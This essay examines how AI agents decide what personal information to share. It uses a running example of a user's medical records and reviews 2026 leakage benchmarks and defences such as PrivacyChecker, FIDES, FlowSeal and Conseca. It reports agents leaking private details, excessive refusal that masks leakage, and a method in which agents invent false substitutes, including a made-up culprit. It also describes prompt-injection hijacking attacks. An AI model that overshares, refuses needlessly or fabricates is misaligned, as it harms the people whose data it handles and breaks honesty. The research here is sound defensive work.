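Dana applies for life insurance and tells the agent to attach her entire neurology file, although the form asks only whether she has had a seizure in the past two years. The extra details might raise her premium. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position as warning users about bad decisions but letting them go ahead. Askell and Carlsmith similarly ask Claude to respect a user's choices about her own life while paying attention to her wellbeing. So the agent should point out that the form does not require the file, offer to send a short answer, and then do as Dana says.

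The agent should not leave out the seizure to protect her privacy. An insurer may be able to reject a later claim if an applicant concealed a relevant illness, so the omission could hurt her.

Suppose a restaurant owner gives staff an agent and instructs it never to send complaints outside the company. The agent can read messages in which a supervisor harasses two waitresses. Everyone who works there has learned not to talk about the harassment, so silence is both the deployer's policy and the established norm among staff.

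Contextual integrity does not require the agent to respect this norm, because an established norm can fail the theory's own evaluation. A restaurant does not need to hide harassment to serve dinner, so there is a strong case for breaking the silence. Sophia Wushanley made a related argument at the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report on. She suggested that privacy often restricts sharing, but that societies also pursue other goals, such as justice and accountability.

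If Dana asks for help with a complaint to a regulator, the agent should help her. If the owner has made that impossible, the agent should at least tell her it can't help, so she can write the complaint some other way. In the US, the Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents employers from enforcing many secrecy agreements that staff signed before a sexual harassment dispute arose. The waitresses may not want an investigation, though, so the agent should suggest that Dana ask them before naming them.

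The agent should not report the supervisor on its own initiative. It may have seen half of an exchange or misread a joke, and a false accusation could ruin someone's career. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic told Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because it did not yet trust Claude's judgement about when to do it.

**Two countries' laws.** An agent can avoid many conflicts between national laws by following the stricter one. If Irish law requires Dana's explicit consent for a disclosure and American law does not, asking her satisfies both. This doesn't work when one country orders a disclosure that another forbids. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can compel an American company to hand over data that it stores abroad, while Article 48 of the GDPR restricts the recognition of foreign orders that aren't based on an international agreement. An agent should leave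 such a conflict to the company's lawyers, who can challenge the order in court. It should pass the order to them, keep the data, and disclose nothing.

An agent also should not obey every clear law. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 required people to report suspected offences to the police, until the Constitutional Court struck down that duty in 2024. An agent that followed the original Act would have reported its user's friends if it suspected them of an offence. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by focusing on core legal requirements, but someone must still decide which laws are core.

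### Should an agent behave as if HIPAA applied?

HIPAA does not protect the copy of Dana's letter that a consumer agent fetches, but the agent's company could choose to treat it much as a hospital would. The main reason to do so is that people's expectations of privacy do not depend on which companies the law covers. Few patients know what a covered entity is, and Dana has no reason to think her diagnosis became less private because she chose her own app instead of the hospital's. The company can also start immediately, whereas Congress may take years to extend the law.

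Some of HIPAA's rules would work well for AI agents. Its "minimum necessary" standard generally limits a hospital's disclosures to the information needed for a given purpose. An agent's company could adopt that standard, along with HIPAA's limits on advertising, without making the product much less useful.

HIPAA does not, however, limit what patients reveal about themselves, and its minimum necessary standard does not apply to disclosures the patient has authorised. An agent that stopped Dana from describing her epilepsy to an online support group would be stricter than HIPAA. It would also be paternalistic, since she may value advice from other patients more than secrecy.

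Too much caution can block sharing that everyone wants. Hospital staff have sometimes cited HIPAA when refusing to tell relatives things the law allowed them to say. A model that learned only that health information is confidential might make the same mistake, for example by withholding Dana's medication list from a paramedic. Askell and Carlsmith warn against refusing reasonable requests because of highly unlikely harms, and they reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

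Voluntary restraint also gives companies a lot of influence over public norms. If a few developers train most of the models behind agents, their views about what friends, employers and doctors may tell each other could spread without any public debate. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance for writing model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. But this is mainly an objection to restraint that limits users. A company takes a choice away from Dana if it decides which of her own secrets she may tell, but it doesn't force its values on anyone by declining to use her diagnosis for advertising. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing their defaults and letting users change those that affect no one else.

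### Choosing between the norms

| Which norm comes first | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | Dana controls her own records | Sam has no protection from Dana |
| Deployer's policy | One organisation sets a predictable rule and can answer for it | The company can permit itself to reuse the letter, and an employer can hide abuse |
| Law | The agent refuses clear crimes | Many harmful disclosures are legal, and some laws are unjust |
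| Original expectations | Sam's confidence survives | The agent may guess wrongly or preserve a bad norm |

No fixed ranking of norms handles all five conflicts well. But most of these norms restrict or permit sharing, and few require it, so an agent can usually satisfy all of them at once, for example by leaving Sam out of the insurance claim.

When norms conflict, it helps to ask whose information is at stake. Serious legal prohibitions should limit everyone, but legality alone isn't enough reason to disclose something. Within those limits, Dana should decide about her own information, after a warning if she needs one. The agent should handle Sam's message as he would expect unless Dana has a good reason to do otherwise, such as Priya's concern for him. The deployer should be free to make the agent more cautious, as a university might by keeping diagnoses out of emails to lecturers, but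 not to expand its own use of Dana's data or hide from her that it has blocked a request.

| What the agent should do | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Send | The request is routine and the recipient needs the information | Asking the lecturer for a new exam date |
| Share less | Part of the information is enough | Giving the travel insurer proof that Dana was unfit to travel, without her full medical history |
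| Ask | Only the user knows a fact that matters, or a mistake would be serious | Forwarding Sam's message to Priya |
| Refuse | The disclosure is clearly illegal or likely to cause serious harm | Sending Sam's message to his employer to get him dismissed |

Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. According to KIberblick, the Model Spec has a sensible example of when to interrupt. An agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask if the payee's bank details have changed. For Dana's agent, a similar warning sign would be a medical detail going to someone who has never received one. Users can also settle some questions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set for its personal agents, so Dana might write one telling her agent never to send anyone what Sam says about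 his health.

If the agent shares less than Dana asked for, it should tell her. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means it may decline part of a task but should not pretend to have done all of it. Dana can then decide whether to send the rest herself.

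## How well do agents judge what to share?

An agent can share less, ask first or refuse only if it notices that a detail doesn't belong in a message. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents notice. Most agents finished their tasks but often also sent something they shouldn't have, though a few were much more careful.

### Scoring an agent

The researchers write a scenario with a user, a task and a recipient, then fill simulated apps with emails, notes and calendar entries. They list the items the agent must share to do the task and the items it must not share. After the agent sends its message, software or another language model checks the text against both lists. The list of required items is needed because an agent could avoid leaking anything by sending nothing.

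Suppose the agent is handling Dana's travel claim. The insurer needs her policy number, the travel dates, the cost of the trip and a doctor's confirmation that she could not travel. The agent has also read about Sam's depression, Dana's grades, her exam request and an old prescription, and it should send none of these.

| What the agent sends | Needed items shared | Forbidden items shared | Any leak? |
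|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it found | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | No |
| All four needed items and the exam request | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | Yes |
| Three needed items | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | No |

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses these three measures and calls them conveyance, leakage and violation. Across the four messages in the table, conveyance averages 69%, leakage 31% and violation 50%. Violation is higher than leakage because a message that leaks one forbidden item counts as much as a message that leaks four.

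Refusals can still make an agent look more careful than it is, because a refused task counts as one without a leak. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of the rest.

Earlier tests were simpler. ConfAIde and CI-Bench asked models about information sharing in short scenes and sample dialogues. PrivacyLens (2024) gave a model all the background in advance and examined one final action.

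### How often agents leak

The AgentCIBench test (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) gives agents everyday errands in six imitation apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. AgentCIScope (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) covers eleven apps, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. CI-Work simulates office messages, such as a report to a manager or an email to a client. In PrivacyBench, which Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PrivacyFlow*, an agent does about six related tasks in a row while new emails and calendar entries arrive.

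| Test | Size | Agents or models | Share with at least one leak, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | 117 tasks | 15 | 13.7% to 98.3% of tasks |
| AgentCIScope | 936 tasks | 12 | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks |
| CI-Work | 125 tasks | 9 | 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks |
| PrivacyBench | 986 series of tasks | 6 | 47.1% to 87.0% of series |

The researchers looked for hard cases, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych used a search program that altered everyday requests and kept those on which trial agents both did the task and leaked. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which one agent had already leaked. They also reworded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing, for example by asking for the exact wording of a source. The results are more useful for comparing agents.

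Agents vary widely in how often they leak information, and their task completion rates are a poor guide to their discretion. On AgentCIBench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% of the tasks and leaked in 14.0% of those it attempted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. On AgentCIScope, which tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the one that leaked most did so almost three times as often as the one that leaked least.

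A typical leak is mundane. In one AgentCIBench run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague called Nora the remaining items. It sent her all twelve items, including those about the user's plumber, vet and dry-cleaner. In a more serious case from AgentCIScope, a recruiter asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on some job candidates. The agent included a note from one candidate's background check about a misdemeanour in 2017.

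The same model can leak more or less often depending on the software it runs in. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, but in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% in OpenClaw and 45.0% in OpenAI's own toolkit for building agents. The developer trains the model, but the company that assembles the agent can make the model's behavior noticeably better or worse, which is a good reason to give the deployer some of the responsibility.

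An agent that keeps a secret once may not keep it the next time. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the agent. The chance of a leak also grows over a series of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 88.2% of individual PrivacyBench tasks without a leak, but only 51.6% of the series. Independent leaks would produce a similar result, since 0.882 to the sixth power is about 47%. A personal agent that does dozens of errands a week would therefore need to be much more reliable on each one than any agent in these tests to avoid leaks.

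### What agents fail to notice

Agents protect information best when it looks sensitive by itself. On AgentCIScope, they leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and US Social Security numbers 29.4% of the time, but booking details 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Similarly, they broke Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers special categories of data such as health, less often than broad provisions such as Article 6, which requires a legal basis for any processing. Dana's agent might not realise that a cancelled booking and a missed exam on the same day could reveal that she was ill.

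Agents also struggle when private items sit next to the ones they need. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 33.3% of the AgentCIBench tasks that tested this, compared with 9.3% of those with a vague request, although only 18 tasks tested neighbouring items. Goel and Gurevych also gave three agents only a text description of the screen. The agents leaked at about the same rate, so the main difficulty seems to be the mixture of personal and work content rather than the screen's layout.

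In CI-Work, models leaked more in messages to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. They seem to distinguish roughly between riskier and safer recipients, but not precisely enough. For example, they sometimes told the other side in a negotiation the lowest price a company would accept.

Users can unintentionally make an agent worse at judging what to share. When Fu and colleagues had the user list useful sources for GPT-5 without first removing anything sensitive, its violation rate nearly doubled from 27.8%, and it shared fewer of the items the recipient needed. The larger versions of GPT-4.1 shared more of the information they should have, but also more that they should have withheld, perhaps because small models miss secrets buried in a long document. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer helped only slightly.

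An agent that remembers more about its user has more to withhold. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord, using invented users with more than 100 personal details each. The same detail could be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. The paper reports that leading models shared inappropriate details up to 69% of the time.

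In all these tests, the user has chosen the recipient. An agent also has to deal with people who ask it for information. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulates conversations in which one language model plays a person with private information and another tries to get it. In one scenario, an online school owes a student a refund, and its billing office needs her bank details. She should give them to the billing office if it asks, but not to a fellow student who asks, even though the refund is real.

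The models handled the easy cases well. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the holder and the asker, the holder always shared when the right person asked for a good reason, and never shared when nobody needed the information and the asker had no relevant job. But all four models in the study sometimes gave information to the wrong person when someone else needed it. For example, an agent might well give Dana's diagnosis to a stranger who offered to pass it to the disability office, because the office does need it.

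Suspicion prevented some mistakes but caused others. Ebead and colleagues gave some of the simulated people memories of trusting others, and some a habit of checking requests. The trusting ones revealed bank details during a chat about weather data, while the sceptical ones sometimes refused even the rightful recipient. The summary of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, concluded that no change to the simulated people fixed both kinds of mistake. The November version is more cautious and presents the conversations mainly as illustrations. That caution seems wise because the models were fairly old and the main experiments used only 36 scenarios.

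Knowing privacy law and keeping information private are separate skills. PrivaCI-Bench, which Haoran Li and colleagues published in 2025, uses regulations, court cases and privacy policies to test whether models can apply laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR. Li and colleagues found that models were good at identifying who was sending what to whom, but still needed to improve at judging compliance. Even a perfect score would not prove that an agent behaves well because, as Guo and colleagues note, PrivaCI-Bench mainly examines how a model reasons about a flow of information, not what an agent sends while doing a task.

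### Can instructions or training improve an agent's judgement?

Researchers have tried to improve agents' judgement in several ways. The table gives one or two results for each. The tests and measures differ, so a bigger change in one row does not mean a better method.

| Method | Leakage before and after | Task success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient and the relevant norms first (three models) | 51.7% → 16.2% of attempted tasks | 63.2% → 86.3% of tasks |
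| Reasoning about contextual integrity first (GPT-5) | 27.8% → 22.1% of tasks | 93.0% → 84.9% of needed items |
| PrivacyChecker (GPT-4o) | 33.1% → 8.3% | About the same |
| Reinforcement learning (Qwen2.5-14B) | 52.9% → 33.9% | 2.37 → 2.30 out of 3 |
| PrivacyFlow (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 47.1% → 24.9% of series | 0.97 → 0.94 out of 1 |
| PrivacyFlow (DeepSeek V3.2) | 85.4% → 30.2% of series | 0.90 → 0.72 out of 1 |
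| Vaguer true statements (seven models) | 0.29 → 0.24 out of 1 | 0.95 → 0.81 out of 1 |

Telling an agent to respect privacy does little. When Staab and colleagues tried this on three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the memory tests, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that such instructions led models to share everything or nothing.

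Agents judge what to share better when their instructions are more specific. Goel and Gurevych required agents to name the recipient, and list what would be appropriate for that person, before writing anything. Leakage fell sharply and the messages became more complete, probably because thinking about the recipient also reminds an agent what that person needs. A separate model that edited drafts without knowing the task also reduced leakage, but it lowered the share of tasks completed from 63.3% to 22.5%.

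A similar instruction helped GPT-5 much less in CI-Work, and it made the model leave out more of what the recipient needed. This may be because CI-Work places secrets within long documents such as meeting transcripts, while many AgentCIBench items are short entries that an agent can easily separate.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that divides this reasoning into steps. It makes the model list each proposed flow with the theory's five parameters, decide whether to allow or withhold it, and give a reason. A company can add its own rules, such as never sharing phone numbers. The module works without retraining the model, so a deployer could add it to a model that someone else built.

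Microsoft also tested PrivacyChecker in a version of PrivacyLens with working tools, such as Gmail. With two tools, it cut the leakage rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 24.3% to 6.7%. With three tools, the rate fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%. The smaller reduction is a concern for personal agents, which may connect to thousands of apps.

**Reinforcement learning.** A developer can instead train the model to judge what to share. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that starts by prompting the model to reason about contextual integrity before it answers. The prompt alone can make a model too cautious, so the researchers also trained models on invented examples, rewarding them for completing a task with only appropriate information and penalising them for disclosing anything else.

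According to Microsoft, leakage fell by about a third in three of the four models, and those three stayed roughly as helpful as before. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, leakage rose from 18.2% to 18.5%. That model had leaked the least to begin with, but it was also by far the least helpful. All four models are small, so it isn't clear how much the method would help the much larger ones behind commercial agents.

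Training can also make an agent less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model trained to be more helpful may start to volunteer personal details from its memory, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A deployer that customises a model to be friendlier could cause this without knowing it, so it would make sense to repeat the privacy tests after any such change.

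PrivacyFlow, which Staab and colleagues built alongside PrivacyBench, makes an agent plan before it acts. The agent notes where each piece of information came from and why, and what the recipient already knows, then predicts what the recipient could work out from the message. In one trial scenario, a meeting agenda never mentioned a confidential audit, but phrases such as "remediation actions" would have revealed it to the manager under review. If the risk is too high, the agent removes details, makes them less precise, asks the user or stops.

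This comes closest to the kind of judgement Dana needs, since a request about flickering lights can also reveal epilepsy. PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80% across six models, but it also made agents leave things undone. The share of series in which the agent did everything and leaked nothing fell from 26.8% to 19.2% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 32.9% to 42.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

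Some of the agents' caution also consists of asking the user to decide. GPT-5.4 sought to consult the user on 89.4% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 3.1%. If approved requests count as acceptable, GPT-5.4 looks nearly perfect, but another language model played the user and approved most requests. Real people might do the same after being asked many times. The planning also made Gemini 3.8 Flash take almost four times as long.

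Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the remaining failures and found that about half involved sending more detail than the task required, such as a full street address when a postcode would do. In a subtler case, the agent told a hospital's debt collectors that someone had a "medical hardship". The phrase is vague, but a hospital can look up the details in its own records.

**Saying something vaguer.** An agent can also replace a detail with a true but less specific statement, such as "a medical appointment" instead of "an appointment with my neurologist". *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 792 scenarios. A simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the secret. A correct guess scored 1, and one that got only the category right scored 0.5.

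Leaving the detail out cut the average leakage score from 0.29 to 0.16, and vague answers did worse. Much of the leakage from vague answers came after follow-up questions. A vague answer sounds evasive, so the recipient asks more, and the agent gradually reveals the truth. With vague answers, correct guesses rose by 11.8 percentage points after the questions, compared with 6.2 when the agent didn't try to protect anything. An agent could avoid some of this leakage by giving the vague answer once and leaving further questions to its user.

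The scoring also penalizes vague statements rather heavily, because they deliberately reveal the category of the information. If Dana's agent tells her lecturer that she missed an exam for medical reasons, that could count as half a leak, even though it may be exactly what he ought to know.

Inventing a plausible substitute scored best overall, cutting leakage to 0.22 while keeping the messages almost as useful as before. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is ordinary management of one's own privacy, like telling a manager about a "personal appointment" rather than therapy. But therapy is a personal appointment, whereas their method produces false statements. They exclude medical, legal and safety matters and limit the method to facts about the user. Yet in their own illustration, a woman's partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the agent tells him he has the wrong man and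 invents a different culprit. Dana's agent should not invent substitutes, because she could lose her insurance claim over a made-up illness, and people who caught the agent lying would have less reason to believe anything it wrote for her.

### Whose norms are the answer key?

A test of whether agents follow norms is only as good as its list of what they must not share. In *Position*, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu examined nine earlier works, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench, that used contextual integrity to evaluate or improve language models. They concluded that none applied the theory properly.

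Their main complaint is that researchers replace social norms with something easier to obtain. Some use statutes, but photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate her privacy. Others survey people about what they find acceptable, but personal preferences can conflict with norms that serve everyone, such as the reporting of certain diseases. Seven of the nine works specified all five parameters, but none evaluated whether the norm was a good one, which the theory requires when a new practice breaks an old norm.

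Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that models may change their answer when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. None of the nine works controlled for this fully. Guo and colleagues partly address the problem by running each task repeatedly, which shows how much an agent's behaviour varies when the task stays the same.

The critique appeared before the 2026 tests, but most of it applies to them too.

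| Test | Source of the answer key | Parameters specified |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | Scenarios written by language models, with checks on a sample | Recipient and information; the others only through the task |
| AgentCIScope | A language model's judgements, checked against a law or policy | Subject, sender, recipient and information, but no separate transmission principle |
| CI-Work | A language model's judgements, with human checks | Sender, recipient and information, with the task as transmission principle; no separate subject |
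| CIMemories | A label for each pairing of a detail and a task | The user as subject, and information; recipient only through the task |
| PrivacyBench | A language model's list of who may know each secret | Information and permitted recipients, but no transmission principle |
| Ebead and colleagues | Rules for each type of scenario, which a language model turns into a story | All five |

PrivaCI-Bench uses the law to determine which answers are correct. That is reasonable for a test of legal knowledge, as long as nobody treats the score as a general measure of privacy judgment.

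The missing transmission principle matters most for Sam. PrivacyBench's lists record who may know a fact but not the terms on which they learned it, so a list could distinguish a secret Sam told Dana in confidence from something he discusses openly only by naming different people.

None of these tests evaluates the norms it applies. CI-Work, for example, classes reports on misconduct at work as sensitive personnel records. If a scenario listed such a report as forbidden, the test would record a violation by an agent that helped a harassed waitress send it to a regulator.

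Despite the critique, the main results are fairly good evidence that agents fail in clear cases. Nobody needs a full ethical analysis to see that a hiring manager who asks for a status update should not get a background check, or that an insurer should not learn about Sam's health. A human annotator who reviewed 157 items that AgentCIScope treats as protected agreed with 94.3% of the labels. In CI-Work, agreement ranged from 82.5% to 95%.

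These tests show much less about how agents handle unclear cases than clear ones, because the researchers removed most of the unclear ones. Guo and colleagues had a language model play a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy, and kept an item only if all three thought that sharing it was wrong. Fu and colleagues had a model sort items into essential, sensitive and ambiguous, and revised any that did not clearly match the intended label. This makes the scoring fairer, but a real inbox contains many items that reasonable people would disagree about sharing.

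Some disagreement still remained. AgentCIScope's annotator thought a bank manager should not learn what a withdrawal was for, but that a scholarship committee might need a student's detailed academic record. The annotator also thought hotel staff could know some of a guest's preferences, because this might improve the service. Agents leaked personal preferences more than any other kind of information, so a few of those leaks may have been information the user would have been happy to share.

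## Can software enforce the rules on data while an agent works?

Even the most careful agents in those tests sometimes sent information they should have withheld. Software outside the model can block a bad message even if the model doesn't notice the problem. To do so, it needs a machine-readable rule for each piece of information and must be able to check that rule before the information moves.

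### Sticky policies and data capsules

The most literal way to make obligations travel with data is to attach them to the file. *CamFlow* (2015), a paper on data sharing between cloud services, describes "sticky policies", which Casassa-Mont and colleagues introduced. The sender encrypts the data and attaches a list of rules. A trusted authority gives the recipient the decryption key only after the recipient agrees to enforce the rules. That agreement can be part of a contract, so sticky policies are roughly a software version of Hartzog's chain-link contracts.

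Dana's neurologist's letter could then reach the travel insurer as an encrypted file with the rule "use only to decide this claim". The insurer could not later argue that it had never seen the rule. But the key turns the file into an ordinary letter, which an employee can copy into another file or an agent can summarise. The scheme therefore depends on recipients keeping their promises, which Aleksandr Kogan did not do after accepting Facebook's terms.

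In *Data Capsule*, Wang, Near and colleagues (2019) propose keeping the data inside a controlled system instead. A data capsule holds personal data, a policy on how others may process it, and a record of details such as consent. Analysts cannot open a capsule, so they submit a program to a capsule manager, which examines the program before running it and puts the result in a new capsule.

The new capsule carries a "residual policy", the conditions the program has not yet met. Suppose a hospital's policy requires researchers to remove patients' names and then combine many records before anyone sees the result. After a first program removes the names, the residual policy requires only that the records be combined. The manager releases the data when no conditions remain and the analyst has the right role. The manager also tracks which capsules came from which, so if a patient deletes her data,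 it can recompute every result that used that data.

This works much better for a hospital's research department than for a student's email. The manager can check an ordinary data program because the code spells out each step, but nobody can tell what a language model will write next by reading its code. Some legal rules are also hard to express in software. Wang and colleagues consider purposes such as a "legitimate business purpose" almost impossible to formalise and leave them to auditors. A capsule also protects its contents only until they are released, so it could not control what the insurer did with a letter after being allowed to read it.

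### Labels, step by step

Information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, tracks data through a program instead of locking it in a container. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it for AI agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. For confidentiality, the method has four steps:

1. When a tool reads something, the software gives it a label that lists who may read it.
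2. When the agent combines several sources, the result keeps only the readers that appear on every label.
3. Before the agent sends anything, the software checks that every recipient is on the label.
4. Any exception goes through a separate, controlled step, such as the user's approval.

If the people in S₁ may read one source and the people in S₂ may read another, only the people in both sets, S₁ ∩ S₂, may read anything the agent derives from both sources. The agent may send a text with permitted readers S to recipients R only if everyone in R is also in S (R ⊆ S).

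Suppose Dana's three sources have these labels:

- Neurologist's letter: {Dana, disability office}
- University record: {Dana, disability office, lecturer}
- Sam's message: {Dana}

If the agent reads all three and then writes one summary, only Dana is on every label. The software will show her the summary but block it from going to the disability office, the lecturer or anyone else. The block is inconvenient but correct, because the summary might mention Sam's depression.

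Somebody has to choose the labels. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on tasks that had none, so they suggest inferring some, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. An automatic label like this records who already knows a fact, which is often a poor guide to who should learn it next. The rule would work well for Sam's message, giving it the readers Sam and Dana, but badly for the neurologist's letter, which only the hospital and Dana have seen so far and which she now needs to send to somebody new.

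The travel insurer isn't on any of the three labels above either, so Dana would have to add it before the agent could make her claim. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify before an agent starts work, and a list of permitted readers has this weakness.

### Getting Dana's messages out

The simplest solution is to prepare each message from different sources.

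| What the agent uses | Permitted readers | Message it can send |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, university record and Sam's message | Dana | None |
| Letter and university record | Dana, disability office | Request for an extension, with medical evidence |
| University record | Dana, disability office, lecturer | Request for a new exam date |
| One approved sentence from the letter | Dana, disability office and, for this sentence, the lecturer | "Unavailable until 14 March" |

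Separating the sources takes some engineering, because an agent normally keeps everything it has read in one conversation history. Once Sam's message enters that history, the software has to treat every sentence the agent writes afterward as influenced by it, to be safe.

FIDES can store restricted material in variables outside the history. The planner, the model that chooses the next action, receives only a placeholder such as "letter_1". It can tell the email tool to attach letter_1 without reading the letter. If the task requires reading the letter, a second model with no access to tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable, which inherits the label. Sam's message can therefore stay in a variable without restricting what the agent writes to the lecturer.

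The lecturer needs to know when Dana can sit the exam, but suppose the date appears only in the neurologist's letter, which he isn't allowed to see. "Unavailable until 14 March" comes from the letter, so it inherits the letter's label and the software blocks it. Dana can approve that sentence for the lecturer, an exception computer scientists call declassification. The letter keeps its own label, and the approval doesn't cover the agent's next email.

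Exceptions are safest when they are this narrow. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES, and left out a general option to declassify data. They reasoned that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve individual actions.

FIDES also allows policies that relax the rules for answers that can hold little information, such as yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. This works well against malicious instructions, because an answer like "yes" is too short to contain one. It protects privacy less well, because a one-word answer to "Does Dana have epilepsy?" can disclose private medical information. A deployer would therefore have to control the question as well as the length of the reply.

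### Four systems and their results

Most tests of FIDES concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. To counter this, FIDES has a second kind of label that records whether data comes from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks, and none against FIDES with its checks.

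The checks greatly reduced how many tasks the agents completed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of ordinary tasks across the four settings when nothing checked its actions, but only 42% under checks similar to those in FIDES. FIDES completed 50%, so the variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the checked basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better. The tests also hid data from the planner only if the data was untrusted, not if it was confidential, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that might overshare Dana's letter.

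*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which focuses on confidentiality. FlowSeal registers each sensitive record's owner and permitted recipients, and sharing a summary of two records requires permission for both. An interceptor checks every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient is neither trusted nor banned, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked".

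Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against people who tried to trick an agent into revealing someone's secrets. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items, depending on the method of attack, and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of five rival defences completed 75.9% but leaked far more. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack obtained 34.7% of the sensitive facts from an agent with PrivacyChecker, the module that makes a model reason about each flow, and none from an agent with FlowSeal. In that test, the agent could ignore PrivacyChecker's advice, whereas FlowSeal could stop the message.

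Agents using FlowSeal also withheld records they should have shared. When the person concerned was willing to consent, these agents passed on only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, mainly because they asked for consent less often. In Dana's case, the disability office might never receive her medical evidence.

A fixed set of rules may be too strict for one task and too loose for another. Conseca, the system Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and some trusted facts, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails, which might contain malicious instructions. It writes rules with reasons that a person can read, and ordinary code enforces the rules. For Dana's request, the policy might allow emails only to the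 disability office, the lecturer and the insurer, and forbid deleting anything.

In a trial of 20 office tasks, an agent with Conseca completed 12.0 on average, compared with 14.0 for an agent with no policy and none for an agent whose fixed policy barred it from changing anything. That is a small drop from having no policy, though the trial was a proof of concept. Conseca cannot easily write rules for a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because it writes them without access to the email. Its rules also match patterns in text such as addresses and subject lines, so they could more easily block a message to the wrong person than keep Sam's depression out of a message to the right one.

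In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) consider a user's agent that negotiates with a company's agent about travel, property or insurance. One filter makes personal data less precise before it reaches the user's agent. A home address might become "the Paris area" and a birthday "adult". The rules depend on the setting, so a food allergy passes through for a trip but not for a flat viewing. A second filter turns the other agent's messages into fixed fields, such as price and number of bedrooms, which removes flattery, false urgency and requests for irrelevant details.

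With both filters, the success rate of attempts to extract private information from GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2% across the three settings. In the travel tests, the agent still achieved about 96% of its required goals. The first filter alone cut the success rate of extraction attempts there from 88.5% to 29.3%. An alternative that shared each item either in full or not at all let 67.3% of attempts succeed when tested on half of the same users. It did much worse because many details are partly relevant. For example, an agent booking a trip needs to know roughly where someone lives.

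| System | Unwanted result, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES (GPT-4o) | 152 → 0 successful hijackings | 84% → 50% of tasks |
| FlowSeal, compared with the most useful rival | 31.8% → 0.5% of protected items leaked in one type of attack | 75.9% → 72.4% of tasks |
| Conseca | No leakage rate | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 tasks |
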